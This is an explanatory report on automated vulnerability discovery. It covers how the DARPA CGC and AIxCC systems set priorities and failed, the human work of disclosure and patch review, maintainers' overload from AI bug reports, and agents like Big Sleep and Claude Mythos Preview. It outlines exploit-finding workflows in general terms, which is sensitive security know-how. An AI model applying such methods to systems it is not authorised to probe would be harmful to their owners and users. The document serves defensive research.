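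Brown also thought models were poor at finding a crashing input by reading code alone, whereas fuzzers were very good at finding one. This was reasonable when the contest began, but RoboDuck's results make it look too pessimistic about the models of 2025. More of the models' patches worked than Brown had expected. Brown attributes this partly to asking for small, focused changes, which are also easier for a junior developer than writing a whole application, and partly to the models having seen the open-source projects during training.

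Despite their different labels, both teams divided up the work, checked the results and restricted what models could do. They disagreed mainly about whether a model should be the first choice for finding and proving flaws, and how many of the steps it should choose itself. Brown acknowledges that newer reasoning models try to break down a large problem before solving it. Engineers therefore have less reason to divide up every task in advance, but they still need checks between the parts.

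### Did freedom pay?

The final ranking doesn't show whether giving language models more freedom helped. Trail of Bits' Buttercup finished second and Theori's RoboDuck third, but RoboDuck was ahead until DARPA deducted points for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues think the bad patches probably came from faults in strategy, such as generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Theori could have fixed that without giving its agents any less freedom. The systems also differed in their models. Buttercup used only non-reasoning models, while RoboDuck also used reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

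Stability affected the scores even more. The contest released its challenges in seven phases, and Buttercup's score levelled off after the third and RoboDuck's after the fourth. A likely cause is a Wireshark challenge with 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in total, which could fill a machine's disk. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Atlantis kept scoring in every phase and gained its lead largely in the later ones, when its rivals were struggling. This is a good reason to build independent subsystems, but it is weak evidence about how much freedom to give the models inside them.

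Small faults could have large effects. In one practice round, Buttercup failed after only three challenges because of a problem with the length of a filename. When Trail of Bits later reproduced the round, Buttercup succeeded on every challenge. Atlantis skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path to avoid patching the harnesses. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names, so the rule could have stopped Atlantis from patching anything in those projects.

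Spending on language models closely followed the final ranking. Team Atlanta spent $29,400 on Atlantis, Trail of Bits $21,100 on Buttercup and Theori $11,500 on RoboDuck, while 42-b3yond-6ug, in sixth place, spent $1,100 on BugBuster. But spending is a poor measure of freedom, since Buttercup's tightly organised models cost almost twice as much as RoboDuck's agents. Breakdowns also explain part of the link between spending and score, because a system that stops working stops both spending and scoring. BugBuster proved nearly as many flaws as Atlantis, which suggests that many of the flaws could be proved with little help from a model.

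The Java results are slightly better evidence, since ordinary fuzzing did worst on Java. RoboDuck scored the most points for Java proofs, with 31.6, followed by FuzzingBrain with 29.7 and Atlantis with 27.0. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain relied most heavily on models to write proofs directly. But Atlantis failed on all the challenges based on Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, and seven of the 23 planted Java flaws were in that library. Without that failure, Atlantis might well have come first.

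A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Xu and colleagues, several of whom competed as Fuzzing Brain, tested four ways of organising a patching system on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC delta scans. They rebuilt three in a common framework: a fixed workflow, a single agent that chose its own steps, and a group of agents with separate roles. The fourth was Claude Code. Every system received the source code, a PoV, the change that introduced the flaw, and the project's tests.

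Claude Code patched 16 of the 19 flaws, while the best specialised system, a group of agents using GPT-5, patched 13. Fixed workflows were cheap and fast but brittle. Groups of agents did not consistently beat a well-designed single agent, because the overhead of coordinating them could outweigh the benefits of specialisation. The specialised systems also patched some flaws that Claude Code missed, which supports Team Atlanta's decision to combine several designs.

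Giving the model more freedom probably helps with patching when the mistake is far from the crash, as it was in mruby. A fixed workflow usually gives the model the functions named in the crash report, so the model may never see the code it needs to change. An agent can search for that code, although the agent that tried to repair mruby didn't search far enough.

Three flaws out of 19 is still a small difference. Claude Code used far more tokens, so some of its advantage may have come from doing more work. Xu and colleagues also counted a patch as correct if it stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests, but Zhang and colleagues' expert reviewers had rejected many patches that passed such checks. Those reviewers found that Claude Code correctly patched only two more flaws than the much simpler MultiRetrieval. The two experiments suggest that a freer agent patches somewhat more flaws at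 a higher cost, but not that a maintainer could install its patches without reading them.

Neither experiment tested giving models the freedom to handle unexpected problems with builds, storage and crash checking, where teams lost many of their points. Zhang and colleagues point out that no team had tried this. When Wireshark filled a disk, for example, a human operator could have deleted old files or moved the work to another machine. An agent with that much control might have kept Buttercup or RoboDuck running, but it might also have deleted something the system needed.

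## Where in these systems were priorities set?

In every finalist, an orchestrator written in ordinary code allocated machines and money and chose what to submit. It was the only part of a CRS that dealt with the whole contest at once. If any part of these systems was directed at winning, the orchestrator is the most likely candidate.

One way to check where priorities were set is to ask what the programmers would have had to rewrite if DARPA had changed the scoring rule. If patches became worth twice as much, a fuzzer would still look for crashes in the same way, but a program that divides computing power between fuzzing and patching would need new instructions. If the goal was set in the orchestrator, only the orchestrator should need to change.

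### How Mechanical Phish chose its work

DARPA gave each 2016 finalist 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total, and Mechanical Phish had to share them among up to 30 programs. Team Shellphish describe how a program moved through the system:

1. Ambassador, the only component that exchanged messages with the organisers, downloaded the program and stored it in Farnsworth, the central database.
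2. Small programs called creators read Farnsworth. Each creator handled one kind of job, such as fuzzing or building exploits. It proposed jobs and gave each one a priority.
3. Meister, the scheduler, started the jobs with the highest priority until the processors or memory were full. If a more important job appeared later, Meister killed less important ones to make room.
4. Workers ran the jobs and stored the results in Farnsworth.
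5. Scriba chose which exploits and patches to submit, and Ambassador sent them.

The priorities followed simple rules. An exploit job got a lower priority if the crash it started from seemed unreliable, and jobs on a program that DARPA had withdrawn got no priority. According to Team Shellphish's conference slides, the slow search for leaks of secret data ran on cores that would otherwise have been idle.

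Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call Meister and Scriba "the brain" of the system. Meister stored no state. Meister and the creators recomputed the list of jobs from Farnsworth each time, so they could crash and restart without losing anything.

Scriba submitted every exploit as soon and as often as possible. The team had considered holding exploits back so that rivals couldn't copy them, but found no reliable way for the machine to tell whether a rival already had one. If an exploit was ready in a program's second round, Scriba delayed patching by one round so that the exploit could run before the patch took the program offline. Otherwise it patched immediately. It gave priority to patches made by the methods that usually produced the fastest code. If a patch performed too badly, Scriba restored the original program and never patched it again.

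If patching a program had not taken it offline for a round, the best version of these rules would have been different, but little else would have changed. The team later calculated that Mechanical Phish would have won if it had patched only programs it had already exploited. That strategy also changed only the rules for when Scriba submitted exploits and patches, and used the ones the machine had actually produced.

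### A real change in the rules

DARPA changed the scoring between the 2015 qualifier and the 2016 final, and most of the resulting work was outside the orchestrator. In the qualifier, any crash counted as a proof, and a patch had to prevent crashes. Shellphish's entry therefore included CGrex, a tool that found the instruction where a program crashed and inserted a check before it, which made the program exit cleanly if the instruction was about to use invalid memory. CGrex repeated this until none of the known crashing inputs crashed the program.

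In the final, an attacker earned nothing for an uncontrolled crash, so defenders no longer needed to prevent every crash. Shellphish switched to hardening and built new tools to turn crashes into the two accepted kinds of proof. Its combination of AFL and symbolic execution still found the bugs.

Changing what counts as success can affect the tools, while changing how many points each success earns mostly affects the orchestrator. But points also influenced some tools. For example, Mechanical Phish's patching tool left its protection out of frequently called functions because DARPA penalised slow programs. A team that expected no such penalty would probably have protected those functions too.

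Mayhem's builders divided the work in a similar way. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* lists strategy as a third component, separate from discovery and patching. Brumley explains that the team didn't know whether DARPA would supply 10 programs or 1,000, so Mayhem had to reallocate computing power during the contest. It gave more to a program if it kept finding new bugs there.

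This rule is useful for finding bugs, but less clearly so for scoring points. A machine's attack score depended on how many rivals it exploited, so a second bug in the same program raised this score only if a rival had blocked the first. Once an exploit worked against all six rivals, the machine could earn more attack points by using its computing power on other programs. Brumley does not describe a rule for moving on at that point, although finding more bugs could also have helped Mayhem patch its own copy of the program.

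### Dividing the money in 2025

AIxCC's orchestrators had to allocate money as well as machines. In Atlantis, a separate manager handled each challenge. According to Kim and colleagues, the manager calculated the challenge's budget from the money left and the number of challenges still to come.

Suppose Atlantis has a $50,000 model budget and expects 50 challenges, which arrive one at a time. It reserves $500 for assessing SARIF warnings and divides the rest equally, so each challenge gets $990. Patching gets 25% of this, or $247.50, and the two bug-finding systems that work on the challenge get 37.5% each, or $371.25. If each of the first ten challenges uses only $400, the unspent $5,900 goes back into the common budget, and the remaining 40 challenges get $1,137.50 each.

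The rule is fair to every challenge, but it doesn't direct money to where extra spending would find the most flaws. It also lets unspent money build up for the later challenges. If every challenge in the example used $400, the last one would have $29,900 available, with little chance of spending it well. The real round was more complicated, with up to eight challenges running at once, but Team Atlanta finished with $20,600 of its model budget unspent.

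The team allocated computing power in a similar way. It set aside 20% of its cloud budget for overheads and planned to give a full scan about 1,500 cores for 12 hours and a delta scan about 3,000 cores for six, or about 18,000 core-hours each.

Within a challenge, Atlantis-C divided its time into 20-minute slices. At the start of each slice, its scheduler assigned one fuzzing task to each machine. It queued tasks at random, choosing those with higher weights more often. A new SARIF warning could end a slice early and change the weights.

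For delta scans, the scheduler tried to avoid harnesses that couldn't reach the changed code. It compiled each harness before and after the change, using settings that remove unused code. If the two results were identical, the change could not affect that harness, and the scheduler dropped it. A language model also read the change, picked a few places worth testing and ranked them. The model had some influence over priorities, but programmed rules decided how to use its ranking. For example, if an analysis concluded that no harness could reach a place, the scheduler ignored that result to avoid switching off every harness.

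Kim and colleagues list making full use of both budgets among Atlantis's design requirements. This suited the contest, which gave no points for spending less. By Trail of Bits' figures, the top three teams would have finished in reverse order if DARPA had ranked them by cost per point. Under that rule, Team Atlanta would have needed to divide its budget differently and might not have run so many overlapping bug-finding systems.

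### When to submit

All seven finalists submitted each new PoV as soon as they had it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, in which a duplicate PoV didn't reduce accuracy and a late one earned less. Patches were harder to decide on because wrong or redundant ones did reduce accuracy. Atlantis and Buttercup looked for the smallest set of patches that covered every known PoV, and submitted patches immediately. The other five systems had rules that could delay some of their patches. The last column shows how many points the delay could take from a six-point patch in a six-hour delta scan.

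| System | Rule | Points lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | Hold a patch without a PoV for at least 45 minutes, and submit it only if earlier patches with PoVs have succeeded | 0.38 for 45 minutes |
| FuzzingBrain | Hold a patch without a PoV until half the time has passed | Up to 1.50 |
| Artiphishell | Hold patches for at least 60 minutes while looking for a smaller set | 0.50 for 60 minutes |
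| BugBuster | Recalculate the smallest set of patches every hour | Up to 0.50 |
| Lacrosse | Hold a patch without a PoV until 30 minutes before the deadline | Up to 2.75 |

RoboDuck's 45-minute wait gave its other agents time to find a PoV, which could show that the patch was wrong, as happened with SQLite in the practice round. Its second condition made it more cautious when its patches had been failing. Unlike four of its rivals, RoboDuck did not calculate a smallest set of patches, which may have contributed to its bursts of bad submissions.

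Shellphish may have waited too long to submit patches. If Artiphishell has a PoV and a working patch for one flaw at the start of a delta scan, submitting them with a bundle earns 12 points. Waiting an hour lowers the patch score by half a point and the bundle score by a quarter of a point. If the system instead submits the patch immediately and later adds one redundant patch, the accuracy factor reduces the total by 0.05 points. Two redundant patches reduce it by 0.31 points, and three by 0.75. Unless the extra hour also produces a better patch, waiting must therefore prevent three redundant patches for that flaw to make up for the lost points.

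Team Atlanta could have submitted patches without PoVs but decided against it after long debate, partly because of tests on its own benchmark (the team's account gives no figures). Team members made this strategic choice before the round, and the orchestrator only carried it out.

The time limit also affected how some agents worked. Theori ran three agents at once on every PoV because speed earned points. Without that reward, Theori could have run them one after another and often saved the cost of the second and third. The scoring rule therefore influenced the part of RoboDuck where models had the most freedom, although the agents themselves were only trying to crash a program.

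### How the orchestrators failed

The CGC final lasted about ten hours. AIxCC finalists had to prepare for a round of up to ten days, according to lkmidas, and no one could restart a system that stopped. The table separates causes that teams confirmed from those that are only likely.

| System | What happened | Cause | How certain is the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | Made 185 of its 187 successful attacks in the first 49 of 95 rounds, and later stopped playing | Took too long to receive data | One analyst's explanation |
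| Mechanical Phish | Found more than 40 exploitable crashes but produced 15 exploits | A leftover check and unidentified scheduling faults | The team confirmed the check but never explained the rest |
| Buttercup | Score levelled off after the third of seven phases | Wireshark build of about 1 TB | Hypothesis |
| RoboDuck | Score levelled off after the fourth phase | The same build, perhaps made worse by old work still running | Hypothesis |
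| Lacrosse | Stopped contributing after the early phases | Main scheduling computer ran out of memory | The team's own finding |
| Artiphishell | Spent $2,900 of $50,000 on models | Wrong setting for the model budget | The team reported the wrong setting, but its link to the low spending is a guess |

The explanation for Mayhem comes from *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), an analysis of DARPA's data. The explanation is plausible but not established, because scores can show when a machine stopped but not why. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported the day after the final that Mayhem had crashed more than halfway through, after leading for most of the contest.

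Zhang and colleagues could not determine the causes for Buttercup and RoboDuck because teams chose which of their logs to send to the organisers. The timing fits the Wireshark explanation, since the Wireshark challenge arrived in the third phase. According to RoboDuck's logs, its models were working on a first-phase challenge during the third phase, which suggests that the system wasn't clearing away finished tasks. That could have used up machines or storage it needed for Wireshark.

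If Shellphish's budget setting was too low, it probably hurt the search for bugs. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits noted that the component that wrote grammars for Shellphish's fuzzers normally used a sizable part of the model budget.

Backup machines didn't help with many of these faults, because a spare server runs the same faulty scheduling code as the original. Mechanical Phish kept five copies of its database on different servers, and if the main copy failed, another took over. But Shellphish's *The Mechanical Phish* reports another fault that spare servers couldn't fix, which was that the system started jobs too slowly to keep all the servers busy. The team found it a few days before the final and could only work around it.

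Short tests made such faults hard to find. DARPA let the CGC teams practise against its real contest system at unannounced times, usually for about 30 minutes, or five rounds. One session began while Shellphish's database was offline, so the team started components by hand and kept the database on paper. Such a session tested the connection to the organisers but could not reveal a fault that took 50 rounds to appear.

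Longer practice rounds helped in AIxCC but still gave teams some false confidence. Trail of Bits' slides, *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, report that Buttercup found and patched a flaw in each of the first practice round's two challenges, using about $1,000 of the $30,000 available. It then crashed badly in the second round, which had 15 challenges.

Atlantis's orchestrator was designed to keep the system working when parts of it failed. It gave each challenge its own machines, so a failure on one challenge would not stop work on the others. If its fastest fuzzer crashed more than ten times in a slice, the system switched to AFL++, and if that failed, to the slower but more reliable libFuzzer. These precautions may explain how Atlantis won despite failing on every Apache POI challenge.

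Atlantis also lost points because of some of its limits. It allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, so that one difficult flaw couldn't hold up dozens of others. For one Wireshark flaw, building the program took most of that time. One of Atlantis's patching agents later repaired that flaw when Zhang and colleagues tested it in a laboratory without the deadline.

### Did the orchestrators pursue a goal?

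These systems arguably did set priorities. Meister dropped a job when a more valuable one appeared, Mayhem moved computing power to programs where its search was going well, and RoboDuck held back doubtful patches when its earlier ones had failed. All three chose actions over many hours in response to events their programmers could not foresee, and their choices generally raised the score. Someone who knew only that Mechanical Phish was trying to win could have predicted that it would stop working on a program once DARPA withdrew it. That prediction depends little on whether the priorities came from a model or a list of rules.

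But the same person would have expected Mechanical Phish to stop patching everything once it became clear that rivals were exploiting few programs. It never did, because its rules measured how well each patch performed, not whether patching was worthwhile. The published designs also describe no way for any of these systems to read a new scoring rule and adapt to it. If DARPA had doubled the value of patches halfway through a round, the systems would have behaved the same way until their programmers could rewrite them.

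The case against seems stronger. The programmers turned their goal of winning into priorities, time limits and tools before the contest. The orchestrators had a little goal-directed autonomy, since they chose which of a fixed set of jobs to do next, but they could not reconsider why those jobs were worth doing.

This could have changed without an open-ended agent. Each round, an orchestrator could have recalculated the break-even rule for patching. If the programmers had also made the scoring formula an input, a new formula would have changed the orchestrator's behaviour without new code. The orchestrator would then have pursued the score explicitly, while still choosing from the same short list of actions, with the same tools and stopping points.

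## What work stayed with people?

Both contests banned human help only while the machines ran, so any work the machines couldn't do was left to people before or after the run, or went undone. For example, Mechanical Phish's scheduler could restart after a crash but couldn't fix the fault that caused it. Its builders fixed such faults until the contest began, when the rules barred them from helping.

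### Before the run

DARPA and its contractors chose the software, planted the flaws and decided how much a patch was worth. Zhang and colleagues report that AIxCC took two years and involved more than 100 organisations. Some of the chosen projects were not yet in OSS-Fuzz, so the organisers added them. People had also written the 301 harnesses that the machines used to reach the code.

The teams then had to turn the rules into software. By the CGC final, DARPA's list of frequently asked questions had grown to 68 dense pages, according to Team Shellphish. Mechanical Phish couldn't read them, so its builders coded what they understood into the system, along with their guesses, including the bad one about how many programs rivals would exploit.

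Practice rounds let people correct some of these guesses. Before the CGC final, the teams took turns on DARPA's only practice system, called the sparring partner. Shellphish used it mostly to compare DARPA's measurements of patch overhead with its own, then adjusted its patching methods accordingly. In AIxCC, the three unscored rounds were long enough to expose crashes, which engineers then fixed.

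In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Team Atlanta's leader Taesoo Kim recalls finding a serious fault in a single line six hours before the deadline and getting up at 5 a.m. to fix it. This was probably the rule about filenames containing "fuzz" that could have stopped Atlantis from patching. A language model could perhaps have found the fault, but no finalist had put a model in charge of repairing the CRS itself.

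DARPA kept people out of the runs by disconnecting the machines from outside networks in 2016 and by revoking the teams' cloud access in 2025. The isolation was less complete in 2025 because the machines sent requests to language models run by outside companies, whose staff were still keeping that part of each CRS working.

### Telling the maintainers

A CRS's job ended when it submitted its results to the organisers, so people had to tell the maintainers about the 25 zero-days that the AIxCC systems had found in software in use.

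Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest for DARPA, handled this with OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software, and the security company ADALogics. Zhang and colleagues report that they contacted each project privately, usually by email or through a security mailing list, and sent the PoV with advice on fixing the flaw. They kept the details secret until the project released a fix or 90 days had passed. For 13 of the 25 flaws, no machine had produced a working patch, so a person had to write one or find another tool that could.

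Fixing the source code doesn't protect anyone who is still running the old version. At the award ceremony, the US deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* quotes him explaining that hospitals run all day and "don't get to reboot". The AIxCC machines took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch, so even instant patches would hardly have shortened the 491 days.

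### From released code to a usable tool

The finalists had to publish their systems to collect their prize money. Four were public on the day DARPA named the winners, and all seven were by 22 September 2025. DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for teams that put their technology to use, payable $10,000 at a time, up to $200,000 per team. According to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, by ARPA-H, the federal health research agency that co-sponsored AIxCC, this money was for work on software relevant to infrastructure, including hospital systems. The $1.4 million was about a sixth of the $8.5 million that the top three teams had won.

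More than six months after the code for all seven systems was published, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that they were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and was written for a contest environment that had been shut down. Each team had written its own software for tracking model spending and for rebuilding and testing patched programs, so nobody could combine one system's fuzzer with another's patcher without rewriting one of them. Four teams, though, had released a version or instructions for running their system locally, including a version of Buttercup that works on a laptop.

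Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built OSS-CRS to remove these obstacles. It is a framework for running any CRS that someone has adapted to it. The user supplies a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and one configuration file, which lists the systems to run and gives each a share of the processors, memory and model budget. OSS-CRS then works in three steps:

1. It prepares the analysis tools, which don't depend on the project and can be reused.
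2. It compiles the project.
3. It runs the chosen systems in separate containers and passes seeds, PoVs and patches between them.

All requests to language models go through a proxy, which rejects any that would exceed a system's budget. Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis and ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity.

That is good evidence that Atlantis works outside the contest, though its developers were among the people running it. A user still has to choose the project, set the budget and decide what to do with the results. Since OSS-CRS relies on the OSS-Fuzz format, it works on more than 1,000 projects for which people have already written build files and harnesses. For other software, someone has to write them first.

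By late 2026, the contest's influence was easier to see in its researchers' work than in everyday use of the seven released systems. Taesoo Kim wrote about Microsoft's FORGE Lab, a vulnerability research group, in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (2026). Cen Zhang, who led the study of AIxCC, was working there too. The lab used an AI system, Codename MDASH, to search the Linux kernel. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 fixes that the kernel's developers accepted and 33 CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

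AI companies were offering similar services directly. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. The scanner looks for flaws in open-source projects and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes.

### The maintainers' workload

Somebody has to read the reports that all of these tools produce. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Robinson said that many of the people sending reports by then didn't know enough to answer a maintainer's questions.

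At first, the main problem with AI vulnerability reports was that they described flaws that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one such report sent to the curl project. It named a function that did not exist and described a crash and a debugging session that never happened. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the project's bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

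Reports kept arriving in large numbers, but by autumn Stenberg was describing them as high quality, with few invented flaws. This improvement did not reduce the work, because a good report takes longer to handle than a bad one. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a made-up function in a minute, but has to understand a real bug before deciding whether an attacker could use it, which Stenberg says takes hours to days per issue. Many reports turn out to describe ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and others are duplicates, since several people run the same tools on the same code.

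JavaScript projects had similar problems. The OpenJS Foundation supports many of them, and its team that publishes CVEs for their flaws stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, following a break that curl had taken in the summer. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the sorting and patching, and that the team wanted to show that taking a break was acceptable. No emergency came up. The team published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total so far, even though it stopped work on the 17th.

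The code-hosting site GitHub had the same growth. In *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, Evans (2026) writes that more projects were opening a private channel for vulnerability reports and that researchers were using it more than ever.

AIxCC anticipated part of this problem by making a patch worth three times as much as a PoV. Stenberg complains that reports rarely contain fixes. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg likewise complained that Google had sent them valid bugs without patches, and called the reports "CVE slop". But a patch helps only if checking it takes the maintainer less time than writing one, and reviewers have found that many plausible patches are wrong.

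### Who checked the 99 reports?

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft published the results of a pilot that tried to send maintainers less material, but of higher quality. Codename MDASH had produced thousands of raw findings in six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that these became 99 checked, private reports. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. The rest were not necessarily all false alarms, because some were duplicates.

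People did the final checking. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven FORGE Lab researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the project. They spent about two days on each project. GitHub's Security Lab also requires a researcher to check every report from its own AI audits, according to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026).

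By 15 November, the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing tool and one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that checked reports with suggested fixes were much faster to handle. At half an hour each, 200 unchecked reports would take 100 hours to read. The pilot had no comparison group, and Microsoft had a reason to present the results well because it announced a new security model alongside the pilot. Even so, the 55 accepted fixes are strong evidence that the reports were useful.

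If two days per project means two days of one person's time, checking 1,000 projects once would take that person about nine years. If all seven researchers worked for both days, it would take seven times as much labour. The pilot moved much of the checking from volunteers to paid specialists, which helped the volunteers, but it could only cover as many projects as the specialists had time for.

Maintainers disagree about which step is now the slowest. Stenberg says that fixing a flaw in curl is usually quick once someone has confirmed it. A maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library in the pilot, told GitHub that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them, which depended on maintainers' limited time. Both could be right about their own projects. In the pilot, 44 confirmed flaws were still unfixed in mid-November, so confirmation was not the only delay.

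### Ability and responsibility

People kept some of this work because machines were bad at it, and some because a person or organisation has to answer for the result. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether anyone would still want a person to do the task if a machine never made mistakes at it.

| Work | Who did it | Would people keep it if machines were reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing harnesses and build files | Open-source developers and contest organisers | No |
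| Repairing the CRS | The teams | No |
| Checking that a reported flaw is real | Maintainers, or specialists in the pilot | Mostly not |
| Choosing targets and scoring rules | DARPA and its contractors | Yes |
| Deciding when to disclose a flaw | Kudu Dynamics and its partners | Yes |
| Accepting a patch | Maintainers | Yes |
| Installing it in a hospital | The hospital | Yes |

The difficulty of a task had little to do with whether it stayed with people. Disclosure stayed with them, although a short program could email a maintainer and count 90 days. Publishing a PoV too early gives attackers a working input and can't be undone, so people want an organisation they can blame.

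Checking reports involves both judging them and vouching for them. Stenberg finds AI very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security, and better models would reduce that part of the work. The FORGE Lab researchers also vouched for the reports. A maintainer who gets 16 reports from a known laboratory can ask it questions and stop listening to it if the reports are bad, whereas someone running an agent from an anonymous account has much less to lose.

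Another reason accepting a patch would stay with maintainers is that it often means deciding what the software should do. To repair PHP's range(), for example, the developers had to decide which mixtures of types the function would still accept. They could have chosen differently, so even a perfect model could only have guessed their choice unless they specified it. Maintainers will also have to support the patched code, and every program that comes to depend on its behavior, for years.

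## Have open-ended agents overtaken fixed pipelines?

In the AIxCC final, prewritten code moved each flaw from one stage to the next, and models could choose their own steps only within a stage. By the end of 2026, AI companies were reporting far more real vulnerabilities than the contest had produced, sometimes from systems with much less engineering around the model. In the simplest design, a language model gets a program's source code, a command line, a debugger and an instruction to find a vulnerability, then chooses its own steps.

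Suppose such an agent is examining the program that reserves 64 bytes for a user's name. It might notice the missing check, write a script that sends a 200-byte name, and see no crash. It could then use the debugger to learn that an earlier function rejects names containing digits, send 200 letters instead, and trigger the crash. A fuzzer might reach the same crash after thousands of attempts, without determining why the others had failed. RoboDuck would have divided the work among several agents with different tools, whereas here a single model does the whole investigation and decides when to give up.

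### Big Sleep

Google's Big Sleep was an early example (Google Project Zero, 2024). Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, developed it with Google DeepMind from Naptime, a framework that had already beaten the best published results on a set of security tests from Meta. In early October 2024, the team reported a flaw that Big Sleep had found in SQLite. The flaw made SQLite use memory just before the start of a stack buffer, and the team judged it exploitable. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

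AIxCC had a part in this discovery. According to ITPro, someone at the contest had found a null pointer dereference, an attempt to use an address that points nowhere, which usually just crashes the program. The Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find something more serious.

In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped stop attackers from exploiting a vulnerability in SQLite, and said it believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly done so. It credited both the agent and threat intelligence, the information Google's analysts gather about attackers. But SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to explain how this had worked. If the analysts already knew roughly what the attackers had found, the agent's search would have been much narrower than a general hunt for flaws in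 SQLite. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Big Sleep could do without human direction.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave much more detail about Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it announced in April 2026 and at first released only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they used it to search a project:

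1. The model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses data from the internet might get a 5.
2. The researchers start a separate copy of the coding agent Claude Code for each file, beginning with the highest ratings. Each copy runs in a container with the project's code and no internet connection.
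3. The prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where flaws might be, and runs the program to test its guesses, using a debugger or adding its own debugging code if it wants to.
4. The agent reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with a working demonstration.
5. Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting", which removes bugs that would affect almost nobody.
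6. Human specialists check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

The six steps are fixed in advance, but the agent chooses its own next action within step 3, where it does most of the work. The system is therefore an open-ended agent inside a short fixed pipeline.

One flaw it found had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. FFmpeg's decoder for a common video format divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, 65,535 marks a part that has not yet been assigned to a slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but a file could have so many that one slice was numbered 65,535. The decoder would then treat unassigned parts as belonging to that slice and write outside its memory. People had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily for years without triggering this flaw, because a mutated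 video is very unlikely to contain tens of thousands of slices. A model that reads the code can find the conflicting uses of 65,535 without first building a video. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit.

A more serious discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a stranger crash a machine over the network. It involved two mistakes, the first usually harmless alone and the second normally unreachable.

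Carlini and colleagues compared models by running each once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program.

| Model | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

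Mythos Preview still produced no crash in more than 90% of its attempts, though many of those entry points may contain nothing to find. It differed more from Opus 4.6 in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

Anthropic also reported thousands of other flaws that it rated as high or critical. When specialists reviewed 198 of the reports, they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% and came within one level for 98%. Anthropic sent them the flaws that looked most serious, so these rates might not hold for the rest. Outsiders couldn't check most of the flaws in April because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports so they could later prove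 that the reports already existed.

By August, Anthropic was offering a successor model through its security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

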